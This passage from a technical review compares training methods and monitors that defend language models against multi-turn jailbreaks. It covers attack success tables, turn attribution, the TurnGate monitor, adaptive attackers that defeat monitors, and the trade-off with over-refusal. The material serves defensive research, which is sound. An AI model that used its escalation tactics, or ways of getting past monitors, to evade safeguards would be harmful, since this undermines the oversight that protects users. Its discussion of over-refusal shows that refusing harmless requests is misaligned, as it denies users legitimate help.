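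The researchers generated the data by attacking Llama-3-8B, then trained that model and two others on it. They compared MUSE-D with plain DPO on attacks based on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

| Model | Attack | Before training | DPO | MUSE-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Chain of Attack | 11.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| | ActorAttack | 14.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
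| | *MUSE*'s own attack | 36.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | Chain of Attack | 11.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| | ActorAttack | 13.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| | *MUSE*'s own attack | 44.5 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Chain of Attack | 39.0 | 20.0 | 16.5 |
| | ActorAttack | 57.0 | 38.5 | 14.5 |
| | *MUSE*'s own attack | 78.5 | 54.5 | 47.5 |

MUSE-D did better than DPO in every comparison, but plain DPO achieved about four-fifths of the average reduction in attack success. Since the two methods share a loss, the remaining fifth presumably comes from training on earlier turns. MUSE-D's advantage was 24 points against ActorAttack on Qwen and between 0.5 and 7 points elsewhere. The percentages suggest about 200 test requests, so some of these differences amount to only a few conversations. The comparison with DPO is the paper's only ablation of the defence. Its other ablation removes parts of the attack, which lowered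 the attack's success rate on HarmBench from 35.8% to about 30%.

The protection carried over well to the larger Llama model but much less to Qwen, where nearly half of *MUSE*'s own attacks still succeeded. Qwen comes from a different family, so the Llama replies in the training histories probably differ more from Qwen's own. There was also some protection against single-turn attacks. On Llama-3-8B, the success rate fell from 9.5% to zero for PAIR, which repeatedly rewrites a single prompt, but only from 27.5% to 26.0% for attacks disguised as computer code.

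Mathematics and knowledge scores barely changed, but all three models did slightly worse on the conversation test MT-Bench. Llama-3-8B dropped from 7.14 to 6.71, compared with 6.96 after plain DPO. The researchers didn't measure over-refusal. This is a serious omission because the method trains on early turns, and the model that writes the safer reply knows the attacker's aim, while the model in training sees only the conversation so far. The ratio $S/N$ also comes only from simulated attackers, so it overstates the danger of questions that ordinary customers ask too.

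## Deciding which turn should have refused

A preference pair from the middle of a conversation corrects one reply, so a developer with the transcript of a successful attack has to decide which reply to correct. Asking where the conversation went wrong mixes two questions. The causal question is which turn the attack depended on, meaning that the attack would have failed if that turn had been removed or the model had replied differently in it. The normative question is at which turn the model had enough information to justify a refusal.

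The two answers can be very different. Suppose the bookshop customer names the novel only in turn 1, when asking who wrote it. Without that turn, the assistant couldn't have identified the book and given away its ending in turn 5. Turn 1 was necessary for the harm, but a bookshop wouldn't want its assistant to refuse to name an author. Now suppose the customer mentions in turn 4 that they plan to post the ending online to annoy other readers. The assistant then has good reason to stop discussing the last chapter, even if the conversation would have ended the same way without that remark.

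### How hindsight mixes the two questions

A rater who knows that a conversation ended in harm may blame an early reply for it. The rater is judging that the reply contributed to the harm, but training treats the label as a judgement that the model should have refused. As a result, the model learns to refuse an innocent question.

*When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) measures how much hindsight helps in choosing the best moment for an assistant to contribute to a group chat, a task unrelated to safety. Models that saw the full transcript chose an ideal turn 57.8% of the time. When they had to decide at each turn without seeing later ones, their accuracy fell to 19.0%. Of their choices, 46.4% came before any annotator considered a contribution acceptable, and only 1.0% came too late. People who hadn't taken part in the chats did only slightly better, with 23.7% accuracy and 39.7% of choices too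 early.

Offering help is different from refusing it, so these percentages don't carry over to safety. But the experiment shows that a turn can look obvious afterwards and still be very hard to identify at the time. Most of the errors were also in the direction that would cause over-refusal. In 92.8% of the justifications in their reasoning, the models argued only that the contribution was relevant to the current turn, and they almost never considered waiting. A model that refuses as soon as a sensitive subject comes up makes a similar mistake.

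Better instructions for raters can reduce the problem. *FLUID* (2026) studies assistants that watch a person carry out a task and step in when necessary. It has annotators mark the first specific sign that help may be needed, the first moment when the evidence justifies stepping in, and the last moment when stepping in is still useful. In the bookshop conversation, the first sign might come in turn 3, when the customer asks about the last chapter. The evidence might justify stepping in at turn 4 or 5, and the last useful moment is just before the assistant sends its fifth reply. Raters could mark the first two moments while reading one turn at a time, with the rest of the transcript hidden.

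### Finding the turn that changed the outcome

Developers can assign responsibility for a harmful ending in several ways. The table applies each one to the original five-turn bookshop attack, again assuming that only turn 1 names the novel.

| Method | Turns it would probably select | Extra replies needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame the final turn | 5 | None | Misses harm in earlier replies |
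| Blame every turn equally | 1 to 5 | None | Treats naming the author like revealing the ending |
| Compare rollouts from alternative replies | 3, 4 and 5 | About 200 | Expensive, and depends on the simulated user |
| Remove one turn and regenerate the final reply | 1, and perhaps 3 and 4 | 4 | Can select harmless turns |
| Mark the earliest turn that makes the harm possible | 5 | None, but a judge has to check every turn | The judge has to know the user's goal |

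Comparing rollouts answers the causal question best, because it estimates the Q-values of replies the model could have given. The figure of 200 assumes ten continuations from the original reply and ten from one alternative at every turn. Removing a turn takes much less compute, since it requires only one new reply for each turn before the last.

In *Not All Turns Matter*, He, Wen and colleagues (May 2026) measured how much each earlier turn in a successful attack matters by deleting it. They removed the user's message and the model's reply from that turn, kept the final message, and had the model write its final reply again. They counted the deleted turn as critical if the new reply was safe, and as redundant if it was still harmful. They call their method TRACE, but it is unrelated to the methods of the same name from Li and colleagues (October 2026), who assign credit to the words within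 one reply, and Miah and colleagues (August 2026).

By this test, 47.1% of the earlier turns were critical and 52.9% were redundant. Blaming every turn equally would therefore penalize many replies that made no difference. In failed attacks, deleting a turn left the final reply safe in 94.1% of cases. In the other 5.9%, the final reply became harmful, which suggests the deleted turn had helped the model resist.

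These percentages are rough, partly because a regenerated reply can differ from the original by chance. Suppose a model's final reply is harmful 70% of the time, with or without a certain turn. A single reply regenerated without that turn will be safe 30% of the time, and in those cases the test will wrongly count the turn as critical. A developer can correct for this by regenerating the reply several times with the full history and several times with the turn removed, then comparing how often the replies are harmful.

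The test can also miss turns that matter together. If the bookshop assistant reveals who survives in both turn 3 and turn 4, deleting either turn alone changes nothing, so the test treats both as redundant. Deletion can make the conversation incoherent. If the user asks the assistant to combine its last three answers and one is missing, the assistant may give a safe reply only because the request makes less sense. Deleting a turn also differs from refusing, because a refusal stays in the history and may lead the user to try something else.

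In many attacks, no single earlier turn is decisive. For their training data, He and colleagues collected 4,464 successful attacks but found only 2,528 critical turns before the last turn, so at least 1,936 of the attacks (43%) had none. Some of these may have succeeded in the first turn. The rest would still have worked if any one earlier turn had been removed.

### Whether correcting earlier turns makes a model safer

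He and colleagues also used the critical turns to train a defence. They call a critical turn a latent-risk turn if the model's reply was harmless in itself. A language model rewrites that reply so that it still answers the question but omits details that would help with later misuse, and adds that the information is only for legitimate purposes. In the bookshop, the assistant might still list the characters in the last chapter but decline to discuss what happens to them. Replies that were already harmful, including the final one, become refusals or safe alternatives.

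Each original reply and its rewrite form a preference pair with the same conversation history, which ordinary DPO can train on. Latent-risk turns supply 2,248 pairs and harmful replies supply 4,777. He et al. trained Qwen2.5-7B with and without the latent-risk pairs. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

| Attack | Before training | Pairs from harmful replies only | Latent-risk pairs added |
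|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 47.17 | 17.61 | 15.72 |
| *MUSE*'s attack | 51.57 | 1.26 | 1.89 |
| He and colleagues' own attack | 87.84 | 10.06 | 9.43 |
| Average, as published | 58.63 | 9.64 | 9.01 |

The three results before training average 62.19%, so the published 58.63% is probably an error, but this doesn't affect the comparison between the two trained models. Adding the latent-risk pairs lowered the average ASR by only 0.63 percentage points, after the other pairs had lowered it by about 49. The percentages match a test set of 159 requests per attack. On that basis, successful attacks fell from 46 to 43 out of 477, a difference that could easily be chance. ActorAttack succeeded three fewer times, He and colleagues' own attack one fewer, and *MUSE*'s one more.

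He and colleagues conclude that the latent-risk pairs allow earlier intervention without over-refusal. Their results table doesn't support the claim about over-refusal, because it covers attacks and general ability but not refusals of harmless requests. Accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, rose from 32.0% to 35.6% when they added the pairs, but science questions don't test how the model treats an ordinary user who asks about a sensitive subject.

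As in *MUSE*, the rewrites depend on hindsight, because the model that writes them knows the attacker's goal. All the pairs come from successful attacks, so the model doesn't learn from them to give a plain answer to a harmless user who asks the same question. A narrower answer burdens that user less than a refusal would, but over thousands of conversations the model could still learn to add warnings where nobody needs them. A developer who uses latent-risk pairs should balance them with harmless conversations that contain the same early questions and in which the full answer is marked as preferred.

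Ma and colleagues take the opposite approach and reward only the final turn. They argue that in a multi-turn attack, the harmful request comes at the end, after innocuous turns. If every turn earned a reward, most of the training signal would come from easy turns, and the model would learn to defend itself only where that is easy. Consistent with this, safety dropped when they spread the outcome reward over every turn, though this variant also had the lowest over-refusal in the ablation.

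Dilution could explain both effects. If a conversation has five replies of equal length and the update averages over all their tokens, the final reply supplies a fifth of the update. The model would change less than one trained on the final reply alone, so its safety and its over-refusal would both increase less.

The case for scoring only the final turn is strongest for data like that of Ma and colleagues, who train on scripted attacks that put the harmful request in the last message and so know in advance where a refusal belongs. In an open conversation, an earlier reply may already be harmful. A reward based on the lowest-scoring turn would penalize that reply, while one based only on the final turn would not. Alternatively, a developer could cut off each training conversation at its first harmful reply, so that the final turn is always the one that needs correcting.

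The two studies are compatible because they treat the earlier turns differently. Ma and colleagues spread one outcome over all of them, which gives the model no information about which reply mattered or what it should have written instead. He and colleagues select particular turns and supply a better reply for each. The results also broadly agree, since He and colleagues got nearly all of their improvement from correcting replies that were already harmful. A few of those replies came before the last turn, so this differs slightly from training only on the final one.

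It therefore makes sense for developers to correct the harmful replies first. Using pairs from earlier, harmless turns needs a clearer justification than either study provides. This could be a test in which the model refuses a request after a short build-up but still fails on the same request after a long one.

### The earliest turn that makes the harm possible

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, propose a definition that takes both questions into account. They look for the first turn at which the conversation as a whole gives the user enough information to carry out a harmful goal $g$. With $h_t$ for the history and $a_t$ for the model's reply, this closure turn is

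$$t^*=\min\{\,t:\ \mathrm{Suff}(h_t,a_t,g)=1\,\},$$

where $\mathrm{Suff}$ equals 1 if the information is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. If no turn qualifies, $t^*$ is infinite.

The closure turn depends on the model's replies as well as the user's messages. If the bookshop assistant's reply in turn 4 says only that the mood is sad, the ending is still safe, and the closure turn is 5. If the reply says that everyone is grieving for the heroine, the closure turn is 4, even though the customer asked the same question. A system that reads only the user's messages can't distinguish these cases.

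Shen and colleagues use the definition to train TurnGate, a separate monitor that reads each reply before the user sees it and either allows or blocks it. TurnGate's rewards depend on when it acts.

| Decision | Before the closure turn | At the closure turn | In a harmless conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the reply through | Reward | Penalty for a missed attack | Reward |
| Block the reply | Penalty that shrinks as the closure turn approaches | Reward | Penalty for a false refusal |

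In one version, the penalty for an early block is proportional to $1-t/t^*$. If the closure turn $t^*$ is 5, a block at turn $t=4$ gets 20% of the full penalty and a block at turn 2 gets 60%. The penalty makes sense only because harmless users have conversations that look the same up to that point, since blocking an attacker early does no harm that a developer should care about.

The training data consists of 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity. An automated attacker generated the harmful ones, and a judge checked after every reply whether the information was sufficient. A second model rechecked each closure turn, where the information first became sufficient, and confirmed that the conversation up to the turn before was not sufficient. The harmless conversations use similar technical vocabulary for legitimate purposes.

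Shen and colleagues compared four ways of training the same 4-billion-parameter model. The table's first results column gives percentages of harmless conversations, and the other three give percentages of harmful ones.

| Training | Harmless, never blocked | Blocked at the closure turn | Blocked too early | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label per conversation | 60.9 | 28.2 | 62.9 | 8.9 |
| One label per turn, equal weights | 93.0 | 16.3 | 9.8 | 73.8 |
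| One label per turn, weighted by reward or penalty | 84.0 | 34.3 | 27.8 | 37.9 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning (TurnGate) | 83.4 | 41.4 | 40.9 | 17.7 |

The model trained on whole-conversation labels missed few attacks, but it blocked most of them too early and interrupted 39% of the harmless conversations. One would expect this when the label marks every part of a harmful conversation as harmful. The model still beat the turn-level model that gave every turn equal weight on all three overall scores, although Shen and colleagues write that the conversation-level method did worse than the turn-level methods across the board. The equally weighted model missed almost three-quarters of the attacks, probably because a block is the right answer in only a small minority of turns. Turn labels became clearly better only when the training gave more weight to the turns with the most at stake.

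Reinforcement learning cut TurnGate's share of missed attacks by 20 percentage points, but blocks at the right turn rose by only 7 points, while early blocks rose by 13. TurnGate is therefore better at stopping attacks than at timing the block, and it blocked at the right turn in only 41.4% of harmful conversations. How many attacks it misses also depends on the subject it was trained on. A version trained on chemistry missed 50.3% of the cybersecurity attacks, compared with 20.8% for a version trained on cybersecurity.

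In a live test, an attacker that could change its approach each time it was blocked succeeded 26% of the time with one round of attempts and just under 68% with five. Existing safety classifiers did much worse than TurnGate on the recorded conversations. Llama Guard, for example, missed 99.8% of the attacks.

The definition still relies on some hindsight, because the judge that finds the closure turn is given the user's goal and TurnGate is not. Harmless conversations have an infinite closure turn by definition, so two users could have the same conversation and get opposite labels. No monitor could classify both correctly from the text. At best, it could estimate how often such a conversation turns out to be harmful. Whether that is often enough to justify a block depends on how bad it is to block a harmless user compared with letting a harmful one continue.

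Shen and colleagues also describe their labels as estimates and acknowledge that sufficiency depends on the judge and on what the attacker already knows. For example, a customer who has read all but the last page of the novel needs much less from the assistant than one who has read none of it.

A developer can use closure turns to train the chat model as well as a separate monitor. The preferred reply at the closure turn is a refusal or a safe alternative. Preferring the helpful reply at earlier turns discourages the model from refusing as soon as the subject comes up. Miah and colleagues arrange their data similarly. They make one training example for each turn, containing only the history up to that point, and check the model's reply against the action labelled as correct for that turn.

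### Choosing a turn by its costs

An invented example shows how the normative question can have a definite answer. Suppose 100 conversations with the bookshop assistant open in the same way, and 2 of the customers want the ending. By turn 4, only 3 of the 98 harmless customers are still asking questions like those of the 2 harmful ones. By turn 5, the assistant can tell the two groups apart, but it has already given the harmful customers hints that amount to 30% of the harm.

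Let a false refusal cost 1 and a completed harm cost 10. The total cost of a policy is

$$\text{false refusals}\times 1+\text{harmful conversations}\times\text{share of harm done}\times 10.$$

| Policy | Harmless customers refused | Share of harm done | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse at turn 2 | 98 | 0% | 98 |
| Refuse at turn 4 | 3 | 0% | 3 |
| Refuse at turn 5 | 0 | 30% | 6 |
| Never refuse | 0 | 100% | 20 |

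The best policy is to refuse at turn 4, even though only 2 of the 5 customers this affects are harmful. The assistant doesn't need to think harm is more likely than not before refusing. Refusing at turn 2 leads to almost five times the loss of never refusing.

With hindsight, a rater who reads only the two harmful transcripts could easily choose turn 2, because refusing there seems to prevent all the harm with no downside. The 98 false refusals happen in conversations that the rater never sees. Showing raters a representative sample of conversations with the same opening would let them see the false refusals too.

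The choice between turns 4 and 5 depends on how bad the harm is compared with a false refusal. The next table keeps the penalty for a false refusal at 1 and varies the penalty for a completed harm.

| Cost of one completed harm | Refuse at turn 2 | Refuse at turn 4 | Refuse at turn 5 | Never refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 3 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 5 | 98 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| 10 | 98 | 3 | 6 | 20 |
| 100 | 98 | 3 | 60 | 200 |

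Refusing at turn 5 is better when the penalty for a completed harm is below 5, and refusing at turn 4 is better when it is above 5. The penalty for spoiling a novel is probably below that threshold, while the penalty for helping with a serious crime is far above it, so one model may need to refuse at different points for different subjects. The closure turn, as Shen and colleagues define it, is limited because it doesn't depend on this penalty. If turn 5 is the first turn at which the information is sufficient, it is the closure turn even though the hints before it may already be worth preventing.

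Turn 2 is never the best choice in this table, however bad the harm, because waiting until turn 4 adds no harm. If 5% of the harm were already done by turn 4, refusing then would give a loss of 3 plus a tenth of the loss from one completed harm. Turn 2 would be the better choice once the loss from one completed harm exceeded 950. Very early refusals can therefore be right for catastrophic harms, but only if the assistant's replies in the early turns contribute to the harm.

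The share of harmful users matters just as much. Suppose only 2 in 10,000 customers want the harmful ending, and refusing at turn 4 still turns away about 3% of the harmless ones. The assistant would then refuse about 306 harmless customers to stop 2 harmful ones. If a completed harm counts as much as 10 wrongful refusals, the total loss is 306 for refusing at turn 4, 6 for refusing at turn 5 and 20 for never refusing. Refusing at turn 4 would be better than waiting until turn 5 only if a completed harm counted as much as more than 510 wrongful refusals. In datasets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations, a suspicious opening looks much more dangerous than it is in ordinary use.

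*Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2026) trained a system called RECAST to predict whether a conversation will become unsafe and how many turns that will take. RECAST predicted 88.3% of the failures, on average 2.41 turns ahead, with a false alarm rate of 12.3%, so conversations contain early evidence of whether they will become unsafe.

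If that rate means the share of harmless conversations that trigger an alarm, RECAST would flag about 12 of the 98 harmless customers in the example and 1.8 of the 2 harmful ones. Seven out of eight alarms would be false. Refusing at every alarm would produce a total loss of about 14, much more than refusing at turn 4. An alarm could still justify a milder response, such as the narrower answers that He and colleagues wrote for latent-risk turns. If a slightly narrower answer is a tenth as bad for a harmless customer as a refusal, the 12 false alarms add only 1.2 to the loss. The improvement in He and colleagues' experiment was small, so it remains unclear whether such answers prevent enough harm.

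The example also assumes that a refusal ends the attack, but users can keep trying. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that use software tools, measures how often a model refuses a harmful request and later carries it out. The rate was 10% or lower for four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, but 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60% for Mistral Large 3.

If 10% of refusals fail in this way and each failure leads to the full harm, the expected loss is 5 for refusing at turn 4 and 7.4 for refusing at turn 5. If 60% fail, the expected losses are 15 and 14.4, so refusing earlier no longer has an advantage. For a model whose refusals often fail, choosing the right turn matters less than making the refusal last. The training data should therefore include conversations that continue after the first refusal, with preference pairs in which the preferred response is a second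 refusal when the user tries again and a helpful answer when the user moves on to something harmless.

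## Testing the trained model against gradual escalation

Suppose the bookshop assistant now refuses in turn 5 of every harmful conversation in its training set. It may have learned to resist gradual escalation. Or it may only have learned to recognise those conversations, or to refuse any request that comes late. To tell which, the test must include both attacks unlike the training data and harmless conversations that look like attacks.

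### New goals and new styles of attack

An attack conversation combines a harmful goal with a way of approaching it, and a model's training may not carry over to new goals or approaches. To test for both problems, Ma and colleagues trained on goals from AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests, using five styles of attack. One test set used the same five styles with held-out AdvBench goals, and another used them with goals from HarmBench. Three more test sets (MultiBreak, CoSafe and MHJ) were not used in training. A model that does well on AdvBench but badly on HarmBench has probably learned particular kinds of goal. If it does well on both but badly on the other three, it has probably learned the five styles.

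The table describes those three sets and SafeDialBench, another public benchmark. The counts come from *MultiBreak*, which counts goals with nearly the same meaning only once.

| Test set | Distinctive feature | Turns | Conversations | Distinct harmful goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSafe | The harmful question refers back to earlier turns | 3 | 1,400 | 961 |
| MHJ | People wrote the attacks | 2–34 | 537 | 406 |
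| SafeDialBench | Covers more than one language | 3–10 | 2,037 | 1,078 |
| MultiBreak | Fine-tuned models wrote the attacks | 2–6 | 10,389 | 2,665 |

MHJ has by far the longest conversations, but most of them are short. Li, Han and colleagues collected 537 conversations containing 2,912 messages, an average of about 5.4 messages each.

These sets are not fully independent, because *MultiBreak*'s starting material came from 14 earlier datasets, including AdvBench, HarmBench, CoSafe, MHJ and SafeDialBench. A developer who trains on AdvBench and tests on MultiBreak should search for goals that appear in both before testing. Good results on MultiBreak, CoSafe and MHJ also don't count as three separate confirmations.

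A test set made of successful attacks can show an improvement where there is none. Suppose someone tries 1,000 conversations on a model that fails at random 20% of the time, and keeps the 200 that worked. Running those 200 again on the same model would give about 40 successes, so the attack success rate would appear to drop from 100% to 20% without any training. The developer therefore has to run the untrained model on the finished test set too, as Ma and colleagues did. Even then, comparisons between different models remain biased against whichever one the attacks came from.

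### Static replay, adaptive attackers and people

All of Ma and colleagues' attack tests are static replays, so every model receives the same messages. Comparing models this way takes few resources and is repeatable, which also makes replay useful as a routine check after each round of training.

The weakness of replay is that a model can pass merely because the script no longer fits the conversation. If the bookshop assistant changes the subject in turns 3 and 4, the scripted request to combine its last three answers can't reveal the ending, but a real customer would have tried something else by then. Replay therefore tends to overstate the safety of a model whose early replies differ from those the script was written for, and this applies to MHJ too.

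Ma and colleagues also judge only the last reply. In *SaFeR-Steer*'s tests of its trained models, this approach would probably have missed most of the conversations that contained an unsafe reply. A developer should have the judge score every turn, even if the training reward covers only the last one.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests with both fixed and adaptive attacks. Attacker models generated the fixed prompts, and half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI did not use to generate training data. OpenAI warns that its older models score badly on this set partly because the attackers designed the prompts to defeat those models. In a separate multi-turn test, attackers adapt their strategy to the model's answers. OpenAI kept these attackers out of training and describes them as quite different from the ones it trained against. It ran both tests without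 the product's protective filters, which is the right choice for measuring the effect of training.

In the multi-turn test, OpenAI reports how often the model withstands all $n$ attacks in a series, for different values of $n$. This measure is much stricter than an average. If each attack has an independent 1% chance of success, the model withstands 99% of single attacks but only about 37% of series of 100. The 99% average therefore understates the risk from a user who keeps trying.

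The result of a test with an adaptive attacker means little without the attacker's budget, so the developer should report how many turns and fresh starts the attacker had, and whether it could delete a refused message and try a different one. In the live test of TurnGate, extra rounds of attempts more than doubled the attacker's success rate. The attacker should also be a different model from any that generated the training conversations.

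Human attackers are too slow to use after every training run, since a successful MHJ attack took about 15 minutes. They are best kept for a model that has already passed the automated tests. None of these methods covers every attack. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues point out that some harmful aims become visible only across several separate conversations.

### Harmless conversations that resemble attacks

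Single-prompt tests such as XSTest can't reveal whether the bookshop assistant has started to refuse everything in turn 5.

A developer can build a better test from the attack conversations. One version keeps the first four turns of an attack but ends with a harmless question, such as whether the shop has a large-print edition. Asking the same question on its own gives a baseline. If the assistant refuses 2% of the time without the suspicious history and 30% of the time with it, the history accounts for 28 percentage points of the refusal rate. Some caution after such a history may be reasonable, but refusing to answer a question about print size prevents no harm.

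Another version adds a harmless question after a correct refusal, to check that the assistant becomes helpful again. In a third, a customer discusses the last chapter at length but never asks for the ending. This version matters most for ordinary users and is the hardest to label, because raters may disagree about how much the assistant should reveal. Those disagreements are worth recording because they show where the shop's rule is vague.

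OpenAI also tests the opposite case, using conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent. A model can do badly on these by missing the danger, and on the harmless versions by treating them as dangerous. Developers need both sets to tell whether a model's judgement has improved or it has just become more likely to refuse.

### Eight training methods on the same conversations

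Ma and colleagues' October 2026 comparison is the best available evidence on how the methods in the earlier sections perform against each other, because they trained every method on the same conversations. Most papers compare methods trained on different data, so a better result may come from better conversations rather than a better method.

The report has already covered fine-tuning, DPO, MTSA and MUSE-D. SDGO uses GRPO with the model's own safety verdicts as the reward, and X-Boundary separates harmful from harmless content in the model's internal representations. Ma and colleagues' two methods have the model write its decision before replying. One rewards the correct decision label, and the other rewards a reply that a judge accepts. In the table, "safe" is the mean safe rate over the five test sets, "MHJ" is the safe rate on human-written attacks, and "refused" is the over-refusal rate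 on the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: safe | MHJ | Refused | Qwen3-8B: safe | MHJ | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.9 | 38.0 | 10.0 | 46.1 | 22.3 | 7.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 75.9 | 55.1 | 14.0 | 59.9 | 35.6 | 17.6 |
| DPO | 69.4 | 46.7 | 10.4 | 80.2 | 53.6 | 26.0 |
| SDGO | 60.6 | 39.1 | 11.6 | 47.9 | 33.0 | 10.0 |
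| MTSA | 69.2 | 47.1 | 10.8 | 84.8 | 70.9 | 38.4 |
| MUSE-D | 67.2 | 45.3 | 8.4 | 85.7 | 61.5 | 20.4 |
| X-Boundary | 86.3 | 52.0 | 16.8 | 64.6 | 27.4 | 18.8 |
| Ma and colleagues, label-checked | 90.4 | 58.5 | 20.4 | 93.4 | 75.2 | 26.4 |
| Ma and colleagues, judge-scored | 92.9 | 71.1 | 21.6 | 87.6 | 63.1 | 16.8 |

Both methods from Ma and colleagues have higher mean safe rates than every competing method on both models. The ranking of the competing methods depends heavily on the model. Among them, X-Boundary ranks first on Llama but third from last on Qwen, while MUSE-D ranks second from last on Llama and first on Qwen.

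Comparing MTSA with DPO tests whether looking ahead helps. MTSA continues a conversation from each of two replies and trains on the difference between the endings, while DPO just prefers the safe reply. On Llama, MTSA did no better than DPO. On Qwen, it beat DPO by 4.6 points, but about three-quarters of that gain came from MHJ, and over-refusal was 12 points higher. These figures don't show whether MTSA taught Qwen to recognise human attacks better or only to refuse more. They also test only part of MTSA. The training conversations were fixed, so the model presumably didn't face the prober that MTSA normally improves in each round.

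### Human-written attacks stayed hardest

Every model except Qwen trained with SDGO had its lowest safe rate of the five sets on MHJ. Even at the highest safe rate on MHJ, 75.2%, about one in four of the human-written attacks succeeded.

Without MHJ, the conclusions would have been quite different. On AdvBench, which uses familiar styles of attack, Llama was safe in 97.9% of conversations with X-Boundary and 69.4% with fine-tuning. On MHJ, where the attacks were unfamiliar, the figures were 52.0% and 55.1%.

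The label-checked method shows a similar pattern on Llama, scoring only slightly above fine-tuning on MHJ. The judge-scored method reached 71.1%, so its more resource-intensive reward seems to have helped this model on the test that mattered most. On Qwen, the label-checked method did better than the judge-scored one. Ma and colleagues call the reason an open question.

A mean over five sets can hide this. CoSafe makes up a fifth of each mean, even though untrained Llama was safe on 84.9% of it. A developer who expects determined human attackers should give MHJ more than a fifth of the weight, or report it separately.

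### The cost in refused harmless requests

Every method that made Qwen much safer also made it refuse more harmless prompts. The label-checked method raised over-refusal on XSTest from 7.2% to 26.4%, and MTSA raised it to 38.4%. These increases are much too large to be due to chance, but the rates don't apply to ordinary use, because XSTest's prompts were chosen to sound dangerous.

Results were worse on XSB, a second set of harmless prompts, where the label-checked method raised refusals from 15.6% to 56.8% on Qwen and from 30.0% to 54.4% on Llama. A model that refuses more than half of such requests would be hard to use in subjects like medicine or security, where many harmless questions sound alarming.

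Differences in over-refusal make some of the rankings less clear. On Qwen, the label-checked method was nearly 8 points safer than MUSE-D, but its refusal rate was 6 points higher on XSTest and 16 points higher on XSB. The judge-scored method was only 2 points safer than MUSE-D, with similar over-refusal. On Llama, the judge-scored method was almost 7 points safer than X-Boundary and refused the same share of XSB.

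A better comparison would hold over-refusal equal across the methods. A developer can do this by training models with each method on several mixtures of harmful and harmless conversations, then plotting safety against over-refusal. Ma and colleagues varied the mixture only for their own method. Without these curves, we can't tell whether MUSE-D would have matched the label-checked method at the same rate of over-refusal.

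Llama's score on MT-Bench, which measures conversation quality, fell from 6.20 to 5.21 with the judge-scored method, while Qwen's rose from 6.08 to 7.36 with the label-checked one. Almost all of Qwen's gain came from the instruction to assess each request before replying, which raised its score to 7.33 without any training.

General ability stayed level, but the test was very unlikely to detect a decline. Ma and colleagues measured knowledge and reasoning by having the models complete plain text outside the chat format, where safety training has little effect. Asking mathematics questions in a chat would be a better way to check whether a chat model has become worse at mathematics.

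### How fair the comparison is

Ma and colleagues designed two of the methods and ran all the tests, so they had more reason to make their own methods perform well and more experience with them. They were unusually open about the difficulties, and their notes show how much tuning matters.

DPO, MTSA, MUSE-D and X-Boundary all left Qwen practically unchanged at first. DPO needed a higher learning rate and eight passes through the data. MUSE-D needed a different part of its data. MTSA needed its original reward scale, because normalising the reward differences had made its training target too small. X-Boundary needed an extra set of multi-turn examples. It also needed a correction for scale, because one term in its loss grows with the size of the model's internal activations, which were about 18 times as large in Qwen as in Llama.

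The rivals improved greatly after these changes, with DPO, MTSA and MUSE-D removing between 63% and 73% of Qwen's unsafe replies. On Llama, where Ma and colleagues kept the original settings, the same three methods removed only 18% to 24%. Llama may be harder to change, or the settings may have been too weak there as well without anyone noticing, because the models still improved a little. Ma and colleagues write that the faulty settings carried over from the Llama configuration, which makes weak settings on Llama more likely. MTSA may therefore have tied with DPO on Llama because its target was too small there, too.

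The Qwen results are therefore the better guide to how the methods compare. On Qwen, the label-checked method beats the best rival by 7.7 points, and the judge-scored method beats it by 1.9.

The methods compared also differ in more than their training objective. Both of Ma and colleagues' methods use a system prompt that tells the model to write down the user's intent and a decision before it replies. On Qwen, the label-checked version of this prompt raised the mean safe rate from 46.1% to 71.8% without any training. This was more than half of the method's total gain, and the resulting safe rate was higher than that of fine-tuning or X-Boundary. On Llama, the prompt accounted for only about a fifth of the gain. Some of the two methods' lead therefore probably comes from the format, although Ma and colleagues attribute the differences between methods to the training objective. Training DPO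 on replies in the same format would show how much the format contributes.

Even with equal data, Ma and colleagues' method also uses more computation than DPO because it has to generate many rollouts. A developer with a fixed budget could use DPO and spend the savings on more conversations.

### When judges disagree

All the safe rates in the main table come from one judge, GPT-5 mini, which read the full conversation and the attacker's goal. Ma and colleagues repeated the scoring with five other judges. The table gives Qwen's mean safe rate over the same five test sets according to each judge.

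| Judge | DPO | MTSA | MUSE-D | Judge-scored | Label-checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 80.2 | 84.8 | 85.7 | 87.6 | 93.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 81.5 | 86.1 | 86.9 | 88.4 | 92.9 |
| StrongREJECT | 77.9 | 80.4 | 82.1 | 84.9 | 89.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 87.5 | 92.5 | 91.3 | 95.0 | 96.7 |
| Qwen3Guard | 77.7 | 85.4 | 83.8 | 83.7 | 91.5 |
| HarmBench-13B | 84.6 | 85.5 | 89.8 | 92.6 | 95.1 |

The label-checked method comes first under every judge, by about 2 to 6 points, but the order of the other methods depends on the judge. MTSA and MUSE-D swap places, and the judge-scored method falls behind both under Qwen3Guard.

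Ma and colleagues describe all five additional judges as held out from training, but one of them, HarmBench-13B, supplied the reward for the judge-scored method. A high score from it is therefore weaker evidence for that method. All five were held out for the label-checked method, which trains without a judge. Developers should test a model with at least one judge that was not used to train it.

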